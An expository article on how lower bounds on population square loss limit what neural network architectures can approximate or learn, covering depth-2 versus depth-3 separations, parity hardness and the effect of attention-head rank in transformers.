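# Lower bounds on population square loss: what they show about what a neural network architecture cannot learn

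## Population square loss and the meanings of "cannot learn"

A neural network computes a function by passing its input through layers, each of which applies a linear map and then a fixed nonlinear activation function. The entries of the linear maps are the weights, which training adjusts. Everything else, including the number of layers, the number of units in each and the choice of activation, is the architecture, and it determines which functions the network can compute with any choice of weights. The classic example of a function that an architecture cannot compute is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A perceptron, a single threshold unit, divides the plane by one straight line, and no line separates the inputs where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0. A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*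 (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives such a network with two hidden units, one computing OR and the other NAND, and a final unit that combines them by AND.

A network with one hidden layer and a continuous, non-polynomial activation can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. For such networks, then, "impossible" nearly always means impossible at a given size. Theorists often prove such limits as lower bounds on the population square loss, showing that the expected squared error cannot fall below a certain number, whatever the weights. People then cite the theorem as proof that the architecture cannot learn the task. Whether that follows depends on what the theorem bounds and what "learn" means.

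### Definitions

The target f is the function that the network should compute. The data distribution D is the probability distribution that supplies the inputs x, in training and in testing alike, and the labels are the exact values f(x) unless noise enters. The network class N contains every function that one architecture of a stated size can compute as its weights vary, within any stated limit on the weights. (A depth-k network has k layers of weights and k − 1 hidden layers, and its width is the number of units in its widest hidden layer. Mukherjee and Talukdar count hidden layers only, so their depths are one lower.) For a member g of N, the population square loss is the expected squared error on a fresh input,

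L(g) = E[(g(x) − f(x))²], with x distributed as D,

and the approximation error is the smallest loss that the class allows,

A(N) = inf L(g), over all g in N.

The infimum allows for the case where losses in the class get arbitrarily close to a value that no member attains. A lower bound is a number ε for which A(N) ≥ ε has been proved. The natural baseline for judging its size is the trivial prediction, which is the best constant output. That constant is the mean of f(x), and its loss is the variance of f(x).

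Label noise with mean zero given the input only adds a constant to every predictor's expected square loss. The best possible predictor under this loss is the conditional mean of the label given the input (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). If the label is f(x) plus such noise with variance σ², that mean is f(x), and every g has expected loss L(g) + σ² because the cross term averages out. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, remove the constant by subtracting the best possible predictor's loss. With exact labels that loss is zero, and their approximation error is A(N).

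### Where a trained network's loss comes from

Training works from a finite sample, and the optimiser has to stop somewhere. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the loss along these lines. Write g* for the best member of the class, gₙ for the member with the lowest average loss on n training examples, and ĝ for the member that the training algorithm returns (assume, as they do, that both minimisers exist). Then

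L(ĝ) = L(g*) + (L(gₙ) − L(g*)) + (L(ĝ) − L(gₙ)).

The terms are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet average each over the random draw of the training set. More data shrinks the estimation error, and more careful optimisation shrinks the optimisation error. Neither changes L(g*), which doesn't depend on the sample or the algorithm.

The optimisation error can be negative, because an optimiser that stops early may return a network that fits the sample worse and the population better. The total still cannot drop below A(N), because ĝ is a member of N and A(N) is the infimum of L over N. A lower bound on A(N) is therefore also a lower bound on the population loss of every trained network in the class, regardless of the amount of data, optimiser, regulariser or initialisation. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and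 Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) states the general principle that an algorithm that outputs members of a class can succeed only if the class can approximate the target. The argument assumes that the trained network belongs to N and that test inputs come from D.

Much of the literature uses a decomposition that looks the same but gives only an upper bound on the excess loss. In the version that Jiao and colleagues call symmetric, the excess loss is at most the sum of the approximation error, twice the expected largest gap between sample loss and population loss over the class, and the optimisation gap on the sample. This bound can show that a network will do well, but a large value is not evidence that it will do badly.

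### A product of two inputs

Let f(x) = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, and let the class consist of the linear predictors g(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ + c. Expanding the square gives

L(g) = E[x₁²x₂²] + a² + b² + c² − 2a E[x₁²x₂] − 2b E[x₁x₂²] − 2c E[x₁x₂].

(The products of ax₁, bx₂ and c with one another average to zero.) By independence the first term is E[x₁²]E[x₂²] = 1, and each term with a minus sign contains a factor E[x₁] or E[x₂], which is zero. What remains is

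L(g) = 1 + a² + b² + c².

The best linear predictor is therefore the zero function, and the approximation error is 1. The variance of x₁x₂ is also 1, so the linear class does no better than a constant. Least squares on a finite sample does slightly worse, because chance correlations give it small non-zero coefficients. For large n, the expected value of a² + b² + c² is about 7/n (3/n each from a and b, 1/n from c), so the expected loss is about 1.007 at a thousand examples. More data brings the loss closer to 1 but cannot bring it below 1.

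The calculation assumes only that the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, so it also holds for two fair coins with values ±1. In that case x₁x₂ is XOR written with ±1 values, since it equals −1 exactly when the inputs differ. A small change of class removes the difficulty, because a depth-2 network with two hidden units and a squaring activation can compute the target exactly, using the identity (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂.

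### One target, a family of targets, one bad input

The product example names its target and averages the error over inputs. Other theorems, which readers easily take for the same kind of thing, assert that some target in a large family is hard, or that every network in the class errs badly at some input. Side by side:

- Explicit target, average error: inf over g of E[(g(x) − f(x))²] ≥ ε.
- Family of targets F, average error: sup over f in F of inf over g of E[(g(x) − f(x))²] ≥ ε.
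- Explicit target, worst-case error: inf over g of sup over x of |g(x) − f(x)| ≥ δ.

An average bound for an explicit target f is the strongest of these. It implies the family bound for any family that contains f, and it implies the worst-case bound with δ = √ε, since an average of squares cannot exceed the largest square. Neither converse holds, because a family bound does not identify which member is hard, and a large error at one input may lie in a region where D has very little probability.

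*A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) proves a family bound of wide scope, and its proof shows why such results rarely identify which target function the networks fail to approximate. The proof compares the richness of two sets of functions. It measures the set of targets F by the packing number M(ε, F), the largest number of functions in F that lie pairwise more than ε apart in average distance. It measures the network class by its fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. This is the size of the largest set of points that can be given fixed reference levels so that, however the points are then labelled "high" or "low", some network lies at least γ above the level at each high point and at least γ below it at each low one.

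Suppose the network class could approximate every target in F to within ε. Take N targets that lie pairwise more than 3ε apart and choose a network within ε of each. By the triangle inequality, the chosen networks lie pairwise more than 3ε − 2ε = ε apart, so the class contains at least N functions with this separation. By a theorem of Mendelson, the logarithm of the number of such functions is at most a constant times the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/32, times a squared logarithm. The theorem requires bounded functions, so the proof first clips the network outputs to the range of the targets, which cannot increase the error. If F contains more targets pairwise more than 3ε apart than this bound allows, some target must lie at distance ε or more from the whole class.

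Suppose a network has a piecewise-linear activation such as the ReLU, max(0, z), and log M(ε, F) grows at least as fast as ε^(−α). Then an architecture with W weights and depth L has worst-target error of at least order (LW)^(−1/α), up to logarithmic factors. Functions on the d-dimensional unit cube with s bounded derivatives have α = d/s, so the bound on their square loss is of order (LW)^(−2s/d). In ten dimensions with s = 1, doubling LW lowers this bound by only about 13 per cent. The argument shows that a hard target exists by counting functions, but it doesn't identify one, and the hard target may change with the architecture. The bound therefore doesn't show whether a network can learn a particular smooth function.

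The gap between average and worst-case error depends on the family of functions. For the smooth functions just described, Achour and colleagues find that both errors shrink at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. The two errors behave differently for monotone functions, which never decrease when an input coordinate increases. With threshold activations and at least two inputs, the worst-case error over monotone functions with values between 0 and 1 is at least 1/2 for every architecture, however large. But two hidden layers are enough to drive the average error to zero, with the square loss falling at least as fast as a constant times W^(−1/(d−1)) in three or more dimensions. The worst-case bound therefore does not imply that these networks fail to approximate monotone functions in population square loss.

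### Three senses of "cannot learn"

A lower bound on the approximation error shows that a network "cannot learn" a target in the sense that no weights represent it, even approximately. But people also say that a network cannot learn a task when good weights exist and gradient descent, which lowers the loss by repeated small changes to the weights, does not find them. They also say it when finding good weights would take more examples than anyone could collect. In both of these cases, the approximation error can be zero.

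Parity is the standard example of failed training. Given d input coordinates, each equal to ±1, the parity of a set S of coordinates is the product of the xᵢ with i in S, so x₁x₂ is the parity of the first two. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, recall that a network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units can compute this parity exactly with weights of modest size. Gaussian elimination can recover S from a number of examples proportional to d, so data is not the obstacle either. But when Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used gradient descent to train a one-hidden-layer network of width 10d on randomly chosen parities, all of which it could represent, they saw no progress beyond chance in reasonable time at around d = 30. They attribute the failure to the gradient, which is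 almost the same whichever of the 2^d parities produced the labels.

Older theorems on parities, which concern algorithms that see only approximate averages over the data, are family bounds. They show that for each algorithm some parity is hard, but the hard parity may differ between algorithms. Shoshani and Shamir prove hardness for any fixed parity on a large enough set S, in one setting. They show that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise and a standard Gaussian start leaves the loss exponentially close to that of the zero network, unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in |S|. The theorem uses a correlation loss, the negated average of output times label. For square loss they prove the analogue only for a single ReLU unit. The failure depends on both the algorithm and the network, since they also cite work in which a contrived architecture and initialisation let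 stochastic gradient descent learn any parity.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, ask how many point values any algorithm needs to recover every ReLU network in a given class to within ε at every input. The number grows exponentially with the input dimension and the depth, even if the algorithm chooses its points adaptively. With 15 inputs, seven layers of width at most 45, weights of norm at most 2 and ε = 1/1024, it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. This is a worst-case result, and for average squared error on the same kind of target, a number of examples polynomial in the dimension is enough. In a small experiment of theirs, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a wiggly one-dimensional function had a mean absolute error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19.

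When error is averaged over inputs, a shortage of data limits how fast the error can fall. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved that algorithms working from point samples cannot in general match the rates at which networks approximate their targets as they grow. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened this result by showing that, however quickly small networks approximate the targets in a family, no method can guarantee a root-mean-square error that falls faster than about N^(−(1/2 + 1/d)) in the number N of samples. The loss can still go to zero as N grows, which would be impossible if the approximation error had a positive lower bound.

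Researchers disagree about what a lower bound on population square loss shows about learning. Some hold that if every network in the class has a large loss, the architecture cannot learn the task. Their main evidence is depth separations, theorems in which a deeper network of modest size computes a target that a shallower one needs enormous width to compute. Others hold that approximation does not determine what networks learn. Malach and colleagues argue that gradient descent on deep networks fails on targets that much shallower networks cannot approximate even slightly, so a target chosen because it is hard for shallow networks may also be one that a deep network fails to learn. A third group accepts the lower bound but also asks for a proof that training the more capable architecture on the same target succeeds.

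## Evidence from depth that a lower bound rules out learning

The argument that a lower bound limits learning starts from the inequality L(ĝ) ≥ A(N), which holds for any network that training returns. In *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth*, Bresler and Nagaraj give this as their reason for studying representation before training, writing that expressivity "determines the fundamental barriers under arbitrary optimization procedures". The only ways around such a bound are to change the task or use a network outside the class.

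Other negative results about learning leave more room for learning to succeed. Gaussian elimination can learn parities even when gradient descent fails, and lower bounds on computing time usually rest on a conjecture that could be false. For instance, *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) gives lower bounds on the time it takes to find the depth-2 network with the smallest square loss on a training set, and some of these bounds assume the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. The original Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. The gap version is the same claim about the easier problem of distinguishing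 satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), up to a polynomial factor. An algorithm that decides satisfiability also solves the easier gap problem, so the gap version is false too. As Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a hypothesis can fail while its consequences remain true. Training depth-2 networks may therefore be as slow as the 2020 paper concluded, but the bounds that assumed the gap version are no longer proved. The depth separations below do not rely on such a conjecture, because their proofs directly compare the target with the functions that a network can compute.

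In one unusual setting, the limit appears even in the training loss. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) studies networks with holomorphic (complex-differentiable) activations, which can compute only functions in a fixed set, however many hidden units they have. For example, a depth-2 network of squaring units computes a polynomial of degree at most two at any width. If the target lies outside the set, the training loss stays above a positive number that doesn't depend on the width, so the network cannot memorise its examples. In the paper's experiments, training accuracy on every such target stayed at chance and the loss curves were flat.

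For ReLU networks, by contrast, a lower bound holds only up to some width w, and what it implies about learning depends on how large w is. If w grows exponentially with the number of inputs, nobody can build the wider network, so the difference between "cannot" and "cannot at any feasible size" hardly matters in practice. This is why the first view relies so heavily on depth separations.

### Depth 2 against depth 3

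Each hidden unit of a depth-2 network computes a ridge function, which depends on the input x only through a linear projection ⟨v, x⟩ and so is constant along every direction perpendicular to v. The network's output is a sum of these ridge functions. A radial function depends only on the length ‖x‖. A depth-3 network can approximate one by using its first hidden layer to approximate the squares xᵢ², whose sum is ‖x‖², and its second to apply a function of one variable to that sum. A depth-2 network has no second hidden layer, so it must approximate the radial function directly with a sum of ridge functions.

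Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a depth-2 network can need exponentially many units to approximate a function that a much smaller depth-3 network computes. For fixed positive constants c and C, and every dimension d > C, there is a data distribution and an approximately radial target, with values between −2 and 2, that a depth-3 network of width proportional to d^(19/4) computes exactly. Every depth-2 network of width at most c·e^(cd) has a population square loss of at least c on that target, whatever real values its weights take. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid and threshold units. For the radial function underlying the target, the lower bound holds even if each hidden unit has its own activation, chosen to suit that function.

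Eldan and Shamir's proof uses Fourier transforms, which break a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. A ridge function varies in only one direction, so its transform lies on a single line through the origin. They choose the data distribution so that weighting the network by it thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. The weighted transform of a network with k hidden units therefore lies inside k tubes. In high dimension d, these tubes cover only about a k·e^(−d) fraction of a large sphere around the origin, so they miss nearly all of the high-frequency region unless k is exponential in d.

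It remains to find a target with much of its weight in that region. Eldan and Shamir divide a range of radii into about d² thin shells and give the target the value +1 or −1 on each, leaving out shells where the density is too small. The target is radial, so its high-frequency content spreads evenly over all directions and most of it misses the tubes. They show that random signs leave enough high-frequency content on average, and hence that some choice of signs does. They don't write the signs down, but the target is the same for every depth-2 network, so this is more than a family bound. (A continuous network can't reproduce the jumps between shells, so the final target is a smoothed version.)

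Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a shorter proof using the target sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), where x and x′ are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. If no weight exceeds 2^d, a depth-2 ReLU network needs at least 2^(c·d·log d) hidden units, for some constant c > 0, to bring the square loss below about 0.00027. This bound grows faster than exponentially in d. A depth-3 network of width 16πd⁵/ε, with weights of at most 2πd³, comes within ε of the target at every input.

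The sine oscillates too fast for any polynomial of degree below d² to approximate it well, so much of the target consists of high-degree components. A single hidden unit's correlation with the degree-n component shrinks as one over the square root of the number of independent degree-n patterns on the sphere. At n = d², that number grows roughly as d^d. Units with weights as large as 2^d can multiply their contribution by about 4^d, but this grows more slowly than the square root of d^d, so it can't make up for the weak correlation.

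Telgarsky's sawtooth functions also separate very deep networks from much shallower ones, and Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proves an exponential separation between every two adjacent fixed depths. Some advantages of depth are only polynomial, though. For functions whose Fourier transforms decay at a certain rate, Bresler and Nagaraj show that N ReLU units arranged in D hidden layers reach a square loss of order 1/N, while the same number of units in D′ < D layers reaches only N^(−D′/D). With one hidden layer instead of two, a tenfold reduction in loss takes a hundred times as many units instead of ten times. That increase is hardly a reason to say that the shallower network cannot learn the function, so the first view depends on the exponential separations.

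### A proof for Gaussian inputs

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) uses standard Gaussian inputs, as in the product example, and a radial target. Its argument adapts Daniely's and is short enough to give in full.

Let X be a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. Write ⟨F, G⟩ for E[F(X)G(X)] and ‖F‖² for E[F(X)²], so that a network G has population square loss ‖F − G‖² on the target F. A depth-2 network with r hidden units has the form

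G(x) = g₁(⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + g_r(⟨v_r, x⟩),

where each v_j is a vector of length 1 and g_j includes the activation, bias and output weight of unit j. The theorem allows any functions g_j of one variable, on the condition that each has norm at most M. In other words, no unit's contribution to the output has a root-mean-square size above M.

The first step is to sort functions by degree. The Hermite polynomials are 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on, with one polynomial hₙ for each degree n. They suit Gaussian inputs because different ones are uncorrelated: for a standard Gaussian variable Z, E[hₘ(Z)hₙ(Z)] is zero when m ≠ n and n! when m = n. Products such as h₂(x₁)h₁(x₃) extend the system to d variables, and the degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors. Every function with finite norm is a sum of parts F₀ + F₁ + F₂ + …, where Fₙ collects the products of degree n, and the squared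 norms add up:

‖F‖² = ‖F₀‖² + ‖F₁‖² + ‖F₂‖² + …

The loss therefore also splits by degree, so a network that approximates F has to match F in each degree that contains much of F's norm. The earlier example x₁x₂ equals h₁(x₁)h₁(x₂) and lies entirely in degree 2. A linear predictor has parts only in degrees 0 and 1, so it could do no better than a constant.

Next comes the symmetry of the target. A rotation U leaves a radial function unchanged, F(Ux) = F(x), and it leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged too. For a ridge function g(⟨v, x⟩) this gives

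E[F(X) g(⟨v, X⟩)] = E[F(X) g(⟨v, UX⟩)]

for every rotation U. The left side doesn't depend on U, so one can average the right side over all rotations. The target's correlation with the ridge function thus equals its correlation with the ridge function's rotation average, which is itself radial. Anything in the ridge function that averages to zero contributes nothing. Rotations preserve degree, so the same holds for each degree separately.

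Averaging a degree-2 ridge function over rotations shrinks its squared norm by a factor of d. If v lies along the first axis, the ridge function is x₁² − 1, which has variance 2. Averaging replaces x₁² with ‖x‖²/d, and ‖x‖²/d − 1 has variance 2/d.

For general n, the degree-n part of g(⟨v, x⟩) is a multiple of hₙ(⟨v, x⟩), so it is enough to average that polynomial. The calculation uses the identity

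E[hₙ(⟨u, X⟩) hₙ(⟨v, X⟩)] = n! ⟨u, v⟩ⁿ,

which holds for all vectors u and v of length 1. With u = v it shows that hₙ(⟨v, x⟩) has squared norm n!. Averaging over rotations is the same as averaging over a direction V drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The squared norm of that average is the mean of n!⟨V, V′⟩ⁿ over two independent directions V and V′. By symmetry one can fix V′ as the first axis, and the mean becomes n!·E[V₁ⁿ], where V₁ is the first coordinate of V. Averaging therefore multiplies the squared norm by

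K(n) = E[V₁ⁿ] = [1·3·5···(n − 1)] / [d(d + 2)(d + 4)···(d + n − 2)]

for even n, and by zero for odd n. The norm itself shrinks by √K(n). A coordinate of a random direction in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, and its n-th power is tiny when n is large. Together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this gives, for even n,

|⟨Fₙ, gₙ⟩| ≤ √K(n) · ‖Fₙ‖ · ‖gₙ‖,

where gₙ is the degree-n part of any single ridge function. For odd n the correlation is zero.

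The last step adds up the units. Fix an even degree n₀, write F₊ and G₊ for the parts of the target and the network in degrees n₀ and above, and let A = ‖F₊‖. Dropping the lower degrees cannot increase the loss, and neither can dropping the square ‖G₊‖², so

‖F − G‖² ≥ ‖F₊ − G₊‖² ≥ A² − 2⟨F₊, G₊⟩.

K(n) never increases from one even degree to the next, so √K(n₀) can stand in for √K(n) in every degree that remains. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, this time across degrees, shows that each hidden unit contributes at most √K(n₀)·A·M to ⟨F₊, G₊⟩. With r units,

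‖F − G‖² ≥ A² − 2√K(n₀) · A · r · M.

If the network has a loss of A²/2 or less, rearranging gives

r ≥ A / (4M√K(n₀)).

Low degrees give only a weak bound. For n₀ = 2 we have K(2) = 1/d, and the formula gives a lower bound of about √d units. The bound couldn't be exponential, because ‖x‖² is a sum of d ridge functions, x₁² to x_d². An exponential bound needs a target with much of its norm in degrees comparable to d.

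### A target with enough high-degree content

Bortolotto and colleagues use F(x) = sin(4π√d‖x‖²) and take n₀ = d, for even d. Let t = ‖x‖²/d, which has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d). The target is then sin(4πd^(3/2)t), and a radial polynomial in x of degree below d is a polynomial in t of degree below d/2. A² is therefore the smallest mean squared error with which a polynomial in t of degree below d/2 can fit the sine.

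No such polynomial fits the sine well, because it has too few zeros. Between t = 1 − 1/√d and t = 1 + 1/√d, the sine completes at least 8d − 2 half-periods and changes sign after each one. A non-zero polynomial of degree below d/2 has fewer than d/2 zeros, so it keeps the same sign over long runs of half-periods. By counting these runs, Bortolotto and colleagues show that the polynomial and the sine have opposite signs on at least (8d − 2 − d)/2 half-periods, roughly 3.5d. Wherever the signs differ, the polynomial's squared error is at least the square of the sine. The probability that t falls in this range does not shrink as d grows, so A is at least some constant c > 0 for all sufficiently large d.

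The formula also needs a bound on K(d). From the product above, K(d) ≤ 2^(−d/2), so a depth-2 network with a loss of c²/2 or less needs

r ≥ (c/4M) · 2^(d/4)

hidden units.

At depth 3, width polynomial in d is enough. The first hidden layer approximates each xᵢ² by a piecewise-linear function, which ReLUs compute exactly, and the second does the same for the sine. Both approximations are accurate only within a ball around the origin. The ball's squared radius needs to be only of order d + log(1/ε), because a Gaussian input rarely falls outside it, and even then both the target and the network stay between −1 and 1. The network achieves a root-mean-square error of at most ε with width of order d^(5/2)(d + log(1/ε))/ε and weights of order d + log(1/ε).

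Bortolotto and colleagues also compare the two depths under the same limit on the weights. A unit whose weights are at most B contributes a function of norm at most about B², so M is at most of order (d + log(1/ε))². Once ε is below a fixed constant, the depth-2 network still needs width at least of order 2^(d/4)/(d + log(1/ε))². In high dimension, the polynomial denominator has little effect on this exponential bound.

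They checked all the theorems and lemmas in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if each step follows from its axioms. They developed the formal version with help from the language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol, and an automatic audit rejects unproved gaps and any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Since the proof is sound, an objection to the first view has to concern the theorem's assumptions or its bearing on learning.

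### The size of the bound in numbers

Eldan and Shamir leave their constants c and C unspecified, so their theorem gives no definite width for any particular d. The Gaussian formula gives one once A and M are set. With M = 1 and A = 0.5, it covers every depth-2 network with a loss of A²/2 = 0.125 or less. (The target's mean square is close to 1/2 in high dimension, so this choice of A puts about half of it, A² = 0.25, in degrees d and above.) With K(d) ≤ 2^(−d/2), the formula becomes r ≥ 2^(d/4)/8, which is 128 units at d = 40 and about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ at d = 200.

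The first view is most persuasive at d = 200. A layer of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ units with 200 inputs each would have nearly 3 × 10¹⁶ weights. With only a million units, the inequality for the loss gives a lower bound of 0.25 − 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰, which is within a billionth of 0.25. Going from one unit to a million therefore barely changes the theorem's bound for the high degrees. This holds for any training method, as long as every unit's contribution stays within M = 1.

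At d = 40 the same formula excludes only networks with fewer than 128 hidden units. This limit is weak partly because of rounding in the proof. At n = d the product for K(n) is exactly 2^(1−d), much smaller than 2^(−d/2), and using this value in the formula raises the bound at d = 40 to about 93,000 units.

Even a bound of 93,000 units does not establish a separation by itself, because the depth-3 network must also be smaller than the depth-2 network. The table compares both versions of the bound with the width of the depth-3 network that Bortolotto and colleagues construct, calculated for the same loss of 0.125 from the constants in their proof.

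| Dimension d | Depth-2 units required, using K(d) ≤ 2^(−d/2) | Depth-2 units required, using K(d) = 2^(1−d) | Width of the constructed depth-3 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 91 | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 40 | 128 | 93,000 | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 200 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |

With the exact value of K(d), the depth-2 requirement first exceeds the constructed depth-3 width at d = 76. Below that dimension, these two results don't show that the deeper network is smaller. The depth-2 requirement is also inversely proportional to M, so allowing units a root-mean-square contribution of 1,000 would cut the requirement at d = 40 from 93,000 to 93.

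The crossover dimension is as high as 76 mainly because the proof's depth-3 construction uses far more units than it needs. The error of a piecewise-linear approximation to a smooth function falls with the square of the grid spacing, but the construction relies on a weaker bound. A smaller depth-3 network would lower the crossover dimension. The theorem is asymptotic. It guarantees that the gap between the two depths eventually grows exponentially with d, but it may rule out very little for a task with a few dozen inputs.

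## Evidence from attention: few large heads against many small ones

Depth separations concern fully connected networks and rely on targets that oscillate rapidly. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, supporters of the first view can cite a lower bound with a much simpler target, finding the vector in a list that is closest to a given vector.

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, and in its attention layers each vector collects information from the others. Each layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Suppose a vector y collects from candidates x₁, …, x_N, all of dimension d. A head multiplies each candidate by a weight matrix to get a key Kᵀxᵢ of length r, and multiplies y by another to get a query Qᵀy of the same length. The inner product of key and query is the candidate's score sᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into positive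 weights that sum to one,

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N)),

and the head outputs V(p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N) for an output matrix V. The layer adds up the outputs of its H heads.

The length r is called the rank of the head, because the scores depend on K and Q only through the matrix KQᵀ, whose rank is at most r. A layer has on the order of dHr weights. Designers nearly always set H = d/r, so that the layer has as many weights as a single full-rank head (r = d). Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, compared well-known models from 2017 to 2024 and found H within a factor of two of d/r in all of them. Over those years d grew from 512 to as much as 18,432, while r grew only from 64 to at most 256. PyTorch, a standard software library, hard-codes the rule H = d/r. The rule does no harm if many small heads can match one large head, but Amsel and colleagues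 prove that for some targets they cannot.

### The nearest-neighbour target

Their target f(x₁, …, x_N; y) is the candidate xᵢ closest to y, where all the vectors have length 1. Since ‖xᵢ − y‖² = 2 − 2⟨xᵢ, y⟩ for such vectors, the closest candidate has the largest inner product with y. One full-rank head can compute these inner products. Setting KQᵀ = αI makes the scores α⟨xᵢ, y⟩, and as α grows the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the largest. With V = I, the population square loss (here the mean squared distance between output and target) goes to zero. The same head works for any number of candidates.

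The lower bound covers a much wider class than ordinary attention. A "generalised" head of rank r may compute its weights p₁, …, p_N by any function of y and the projected candidates K_hᵀx₁, …, K_hᵀx_N, and its output matrix V_h may be any d × d matrix. The one restriction is that the weights depend on the candidates only through these r-dimensional projections. The class includes softmax heads with or without biases, heads that use the usual position encodings, and older designs in which a small network computes the scores.

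The proof uses only two candidates, a uniformly random pair of orthogonal unit vectors, and y is uniform on the unit sphere. Two independent random directions in high dimension are nearly orthogonal anyway. The theorem has one part for high accuracy and one for high dimension.

In the high-accuracy part, r is at most d − 3, and every layer with

H ≤ C · 2^(d − (r+1)·log₂(2d/r))

heads has a loss of at least c/(d + 1), where c and C are fixed constants. At d = 64 the exponent is 50 for heads of rank 1, 28 for rank 8 and 13 for rank 16. At r = d/2 it is −2 for every d, so this part says nothing useful about half-rank heads. The loss it guarantees also shrinks as d grows.

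The high-dimension part keeps the loss ε fixed. A layer needs more than

½ · [d / (2e(r + C′/ε))]^(C′/ε)

heads to get below ε, again with a fixed constant C′, provided ε is not too small for the dimension. The requirement grows as a power of d/r, and the power rises as ε falls. Once r exceeds d/(2e), or about 0.18d, the expression in brackets is below one and the bound is empty. For r = 1 Amsel and colleagues have a cleaner version: at fixed ε and large d, the loss is at least ε whenever H is at most of order d^(1/(4ε)). A loss of 0.05 would thus take at least the order of d⁵ heads. They also argue that about d^(2/ε²) random rank-1 heads are enough, which for the same loss is d⁸⁰⁰. The truth could lie anywhere between, but a power of d is the right form.

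### Counting patterns on the sphere

The proof resembles the Gaussian one for depth-2 networks, with spherical harmonics in place of Hermite polynomials. These are polynomials restricted to the unit sphere. Harmonics of different degrees are uncorrelated under the uniform distribution, and together they can represent any function with a finite mean square. At degree ℓ there are

N(d, ℓ) = (2ℓ + d − 2)/ℓ · C(ℓ + d − 3, ℓ − 1)

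independent ones, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient.

With two candidates, write x for the direction of x₁ − x₂. The nearest candidate is x₁ when ⟨x, y⟩ is positive and x₂ when it is negative, so everything turns on the function sign⟨x, y⟩. Its degree-ℓ part is a constant times

Y₁(x)Y₁(y) + Y₂(x)Y₂(y) + … + Y_N(x)Y_N(y),

where Y₁, …, Y_N are the independent harmonics of that degree. Every harmonic has the same coefficient. The target has no preferred direction, and its energy (its mean square) spreads evenly over all N(d, ℓ) patterns.

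A rank-r head does have preferred directions, because for fixed y its weights depend on x only through r coordinates. The degree-ℓ harmonics that such a function can contain form a space of dimension C(ℓ + r − 1, ℓ). For r = 1 the head is a ridge function of x, and that dimension is 1. So H heads can match at most H · C(ℓ + r − 1, ℓ) of the N(d, ℓ) patterns, and they capture at most that fraction of the energy because it is spread evenly over the patterns.

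This count is a complete proof when every V_h is a multiple of the identity. Amsel and colleagues allow any V_h and use a more elaborate basis built from rank-1 heads. The table works out the count for d = 64 and two layers that follow the rule H = d/r.

| Degree ℓ | Share of the energy of sign⟨x, y⟩ | Independent patterns | Most that 8 heads of rank 8 can capture | Most that 2 heads of rank 32 can capture |
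|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 11% | 45,696 | 2.1% | 26% |
| 5 | 5% | 10.4 million | 0.06% | 7% |
| 7 | 3% | 1.2 billion | 0.002% | 2% |

The usual rule gives Hr = d, which is just enough to cover degree 1 and leaves little for higher degrees. The remaining 17% of the energy lies in degree 9 and higher. In total, eight heads of rank 8 cannot reach about 36% of the energy and two heads of rank 32 cannot reach about 33%, while a single head of rank 64 can reach all of it. Most of the gain therefore comes from going from two heads to one. The corresponding lower bounds on population square loss are about 0.18 for eight heads and 0.16 for two, since the loss is half the error in the sign.

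Adding heads helps slowly, and by this count even 128 heads of rank 32, 64 times the usual number, still cannot capture about 16% of the energy. This result is better than the one the theorem's simplified formula gives at half rank, but it holds only for the restricted output matrices.

### Biased targets and an exponential bound

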